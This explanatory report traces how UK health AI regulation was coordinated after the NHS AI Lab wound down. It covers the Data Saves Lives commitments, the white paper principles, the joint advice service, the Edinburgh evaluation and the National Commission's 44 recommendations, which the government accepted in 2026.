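NHS England's June 2023 anniversary post, *Data Saves Lives*, reported that officials had delivered over half of the strategy's 100 or more commitments. It described most of these as foundations, such as common data standards, a move to cloud computing and simpler guidance on sharing information. Some changes had reached patients and staff. Every local health system now had a shared care record, and most social care providers had replaced paper records with digital ones.

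The claim may well be accurate, but it is NHS England's assessment of its own work, and in a simple count a guidance document carries the same weight as a national data platform. At least eight of the commitments, including a set of cyber security exercises and a guide to publishing code, were also finished before the year began. The Department of Health and Social Care had marked them as completed in the strategy itself, and it is unclear from the post whether the total includes them.

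Many of the strategy's deadlines fell before June 2023, so "over half" may also mean that many commitments were late. The federated data platform, a system for connecting data across NHS organisations, was due by April 2023, but NHS England listed it among the tasks for the next phase. NHS England said nothing about the Lab or AI.

For AI developers, the most important promise was to make secure data environments the default across the NHS by December 2022. Six months after that deadline, NHS England still said that future investment would deliver the change. In 2024 The Health Foundation considered the network of research environments too new to judge. It found that hospital trusts still had no standard approach to data access, and that getting the right data for an AI system often took too much time and money to be practical.

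## Who coordinated the regulation of health AI, and what replaced the Lab?

No single body coordinated the regulation of health AI. The Office for AI worked on principles for every sector, while the Lab funded four health bodies to build a joint advice service. The service opened late but outlasted the Lab. The Lab's other work went to several organisations. DSIT now makes AI policy for the economy, NHS England and DHSC are responsible for adoption in the health service, and the MHRA leads on regulation. In October 2026 the government accepted 44 recommendations on regulating health AI, including several that these organisations should work together more closely.

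### Two tracks

In 2021 Britain had no general AI regulator. Existing regulators dealt with AI in their own fields, and the government defended this in the National AI Strategy, arguing that these regulators knew their sectors and could judge the risks of a particular use. In 2018 ministers had already agreed with a House of Lords committee that a single law for all AI would be inappropriate.

But ministers also admitted in the strategy that, under this approach, regulators could treat similar problems differently, have overlapping responsibilities and leave some risks uncovered. The Office for AI was to set out the government's position in a white paper in early 2022. One option was to keep regulation by sector but add some principles that applied across all sectors.

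In health, the Lab was already working with four bodies on a smaller version of the same coordination problem. The pneumonia software described earlier could involve all four. The Health Research Authority reviews research that uses patients' scans. The MHRA decides whether the software counts as a medical device and what the company must prove before selling it. NICE may then judge whether it is worth the cost, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospitals that use it. DHSC oversees or sponsors all four, which should have made coordination easier than across the whole economy. But each had its own legal duties and forms, and a small company had to work out the order of the steps for itself.

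### The white paper

DSIT published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023, about a year late. It set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The government proposed no new regulator and no immediate new law. Regulators would apply the principles with their existing powers, and ministers expected to later add a legal duty to consider the principles. A central team in government would monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps.

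The government therefore expected health regulators to explain how the principles applied to products they already regulated, and to issue joint guidance where their responsibilities overlapped. In February 2024 ministers confirmed the approach and asked the MHRA and other regulators to publish their plans by the end of April, which the MHRA did.

The first principle probably changed little for a company selling a medical device, since device law already required evidence of safety. But no single health regulator could settle who should compensate a patient after an error involving a manufacturer, a hospital and a doctor, and the question of redress was still unresolved three years later.

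### The joint advice service

The Department of Health and Social Care gave the Lab two regulatory commitments in *Data Saves Lives*. One was to launch the Multi-Agency Advisory Service by August 2022. The four health bodies would run it together, so that developers and hospitals could find the rules in one place.

The Lab and the regulators delivered this under another name, the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which opened to the public in 2023, apparently several months late. It has guidance for developers and for the health and care organisations that adopt their products. It was still in use in September 2025, when the Health Research Authority's *HRA supporting new National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2025) mentioned it as a service the Authority had helped to develop.

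This is probably the Lab's clearest success in coordination, but the service only gives advice. Our X-ray company can now look up which approvals it needs, but it still has to get each one separately, and it may have to repeat some checks for every hospital it sells to. The trade association techUK still complained about duplication in the NHS in its response to the MHRA's call for evidence on AI regulation. It wanted the NHS to assess a product once and other organisations to reuse the result. Its members would benefit from fewer checks, but the complaint matches what the Health Foundation heard from people inside the health service.

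### Unified testing standards

The second commitment was to develop, by December 2023, unified standards for testing the safety and efficacy of AI. There is no sign that the Lab or the regulators published them.

NICE extended its evidence framework for digital products in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI, and the British Standards Institution, the national standards body, published a specification for validating healthcare AI in 2023. A company could use both, but neither replaced the MHRA's requirements, and neither was mandatory for every hospital.

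Later evidence also suggests the problem remained. In research published in 2026, 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing regulatory framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. People with strong views may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are a poor guide to general opinion. But they would still be surprising if the health service had adopted a unified standard that people trusted.

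### What the evaluation found

The University of Edinburgh's evaluation of the Lab ran from April 2024 to March 2025, with separate strands on process, impact and value for money. Its results were meant partly to help the Lab's remaining projects, so some of the Lab's work was still under way when the evaluation began. According to the university, an NHS support organisation led the value-for-money strand, so the evaluation was not entirely external to the health service.

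The team reviewed 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and carried out 12 observations. The interviewees included 22 staff from NHS England, 15 academics, 14 suppliers, eight health department officials and six former members of the Lab, but only three regulators. Anyone from DSIT, the Office for AI or the CDEI would have been among the 17 people classed as "others".

Cresswell and Williams later compared the Lab with two earlier NHS technology programmes, including the National Programme for IT, a £12 billion attempt, begun in 2002, to standardise hospital systems. All three suffered from unstable governance. Ministers and senior managers changed, and the government restructured the organisations in charge. National and local priorities often conflicted, and officials preferred to fund new programmes rather than extend old ones. As a result, each programme tended to repeat mistakes that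 an earlier evaluation had identified.

The Lab's work also fitted poorly with the systems hospitals already had. AI tools depended heavily on local infrastructure and data, and many hospitals' systems were inadequate. Cresswell and Williams found that getting systems to exchange data was a main aim of the National Programme for IT but tended to be a by-product of the Lab's work. This may have been reasonable for a much smaller programme, but it meant the Lab could pay for a good product that a hospital couldn't use properly.

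The Lab's influence on policy is harder to assess. The evaluation was largely retrospective and the Lab had not collected good baseline data, so nobody could measure how much had changed. One manager said the original business case "sort of promised a lot" but had not led to baseline measures. Interviews can show that officials valued the Lab's advice or that a regulator started a project with its money, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the MHRA or the Office for AI would have acted differently without it.

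Cresswell and Williams concluded that conflicting priorities had undermined coordination, and that technology programmes on this scale need national support and coordination across the whole health system. These conclusions draw on all three programmes, so they do not show how far weak coordination held back the Lab in particular. Only three of the 85 interviewees were regulators, so the evaluation also offers little evidence on how well the regulators worked with each other.

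### Where the work went

The organisations involved disappeared at different times, mostly through mergers. NHS England absorbed NHSX in early 2022. DSIT took over the Office for AI and the CDEI in 2023, and by early 2024 neither name was in use. The AI Council ended in 2023. The Lab's last known budget was for 2024/25, and it seems to have wound down around the end of that year without a prominent announcement.

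| Function | Responsible in 2021 | Responsible in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy for the whole economy | Office for AI | DSIT |
| Guidance on responsible AI and assurance | CDEI, renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024 | DSIT |
| Independent advice on AI policy | AI Council | No direct successor |
| Adoption of AI in the NHS in England | NHS AI Lab, within NHSX | NHS England and DHSC |
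| Building prototypes for public services | The Lab's Skunkworks team, for health | Incubator for AI, for government generally |
| Joint advice on the rules for health AI | Multi-Agency Advisory Service, in development | AI and Digital Regulations Service, run by the four health bodies |
| Regulation of AI as a medical device | MHRA | MHRA |

In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and transfer its work to DHSC. This could end the split between the two organisations that shared responsibility for the Lab, but the evaluators' findings on restructuring suggest that the change may itself cause delays.

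The Incubator for AI is the closest thing to a new link between the health service and the centre of government. NHS England signed a charter with the Incubator in April 2024, while the Lab still existed, and the Incubator moved to DSIT later that year. The charter is more formal than any known arrangement between the Lab and the Office for AI. But the Incubator mainly builds tools and does not run a grant scheme for medical AI or coordinate the regulators, so it replaces only a small part of the Lab.

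In January 2025 the government published the technology investor Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which covered the whole economy. Clifford wanted departments to tell the regulators they sponsor to support safe AI innovation, and regulators to report each year on what they had done. For health, this made DHSC responsible, and the plan did not create another Lab.

The government's plan for the health service that July promised a new regulatory framework for medical devices, including AI, in 2026, according to HTN's *10 year health plan* (2025). The government also planned to develop an "NHS AI strategic roadmap" over three years, along with AI training for all staff. The roadmap sounds much like the Lab's unfinished health AI strategy.

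### The National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on the promised framework. The Commission had no legal powers. Its chair was Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant who had worked on STANDING Together, a project the Lab funded. The Health Research Authority and other regulators supported the Commission through a sub-group.

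The Commission's remit extended beyond medical devices to accountability, clinical practice and how hospitals manage AI, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year. The Health Foundation and Ipsos also held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants were open to AI in their care, but gave accuracy the highest priority and wanted human oversight.

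The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main conclusion was that regulators should rely less on a single assessment before a product goes on sale. AI products can change after approval and perform differently between hospitals, so someone has to keep checking them. The manufacturer can't do this alone, because the hospital controls how staff use the product and often holds the data on results.

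Many of the recommendations are for the MHRA alone. For example, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists a review of the device regulations and a way to identify which version of an AI product a hospital is using. The following depend on several organisations.

| Recommendation | Who must act |
|---|---|
| Make sure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard | DHSC, by bringing together health organisations from England and the devolved authorities |
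| Develop a toolbox that helps providers judge whether they are ready for AI | DHSC and the health departments |
| Agree a proportionate way to tell patients about the use of AI | "Relevant healthcare organisations" from England and the devolved authorities |
| State in contracts who controls which risks after a sale | Manufacturers and healthcare providers |
| Let promising products into use in stages, under close supervision | MHRA, working with providers that can show they are ready |

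The last recommendation, staged authorisation, shows how closely these tasks are connected. The MHRA compares it to L-plates for learner drivers. Our X-ray company could place its software in a few hospitals before full approval. The hospitals would supervise it closely and collect evidence, which the MHRA would use to decide whether to authorise wider use. But the hospitals would first have to show they were ready, probably with the help of the toolbox from DHSC. If DHSC is slow to produce it, the MHRA may have few suitable hospitals to work with.

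Some products will also remain outside the MHRA's control. The MHRA recently confirmed that software is not a medical device under the current rules if it only transcribes and summarises consultations for a clinician to review. HTN reports that the MHRA advised users of such products to consider for themselves what they need for safe use. Coordination between hospitals matters more for these products because no device regulator has checked them first.

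### What the government accepted

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives three early dates. The MHRA is to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026. It will consult in 2027 on which products count as AI medical devices and how to classify them by risk. The government will publish a full plan by spring 2027, with timelines and responsibilities for every recommendation.

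The MHRA has also opened the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test ways of overseeing real AI products. This phase will focus on monitoring products after they have gone into use, and the programme has three more years of government funding. The funding matters because the MHRA needs enough specialist staff to monitor products throughout their working lives. The UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* records that the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent group that advises on new technologies, had earlier put long-term funding for the MHRA first among its recommendations on medical AI.

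The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the government had set out a "clear plan and oversight structure" (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). The plan is clearest for the MHRA, which has legal powers and tasks with set dates. It is less clear for the health service, because "relevant healthcare organisations" could mean almost anyone, and NHS England, the obvious candidate in England, is due to be abolished. The government has promised a coordinated approach across the UK, but health is devolved, so ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will have to agree to their part of it.

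Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the skills, systems and capacity to introduce and monitor AI safely. The MHRA can require a manufacturer to report that its software has become less accurate, but a hospital still needs staff who notice the problem and know what to do about it.
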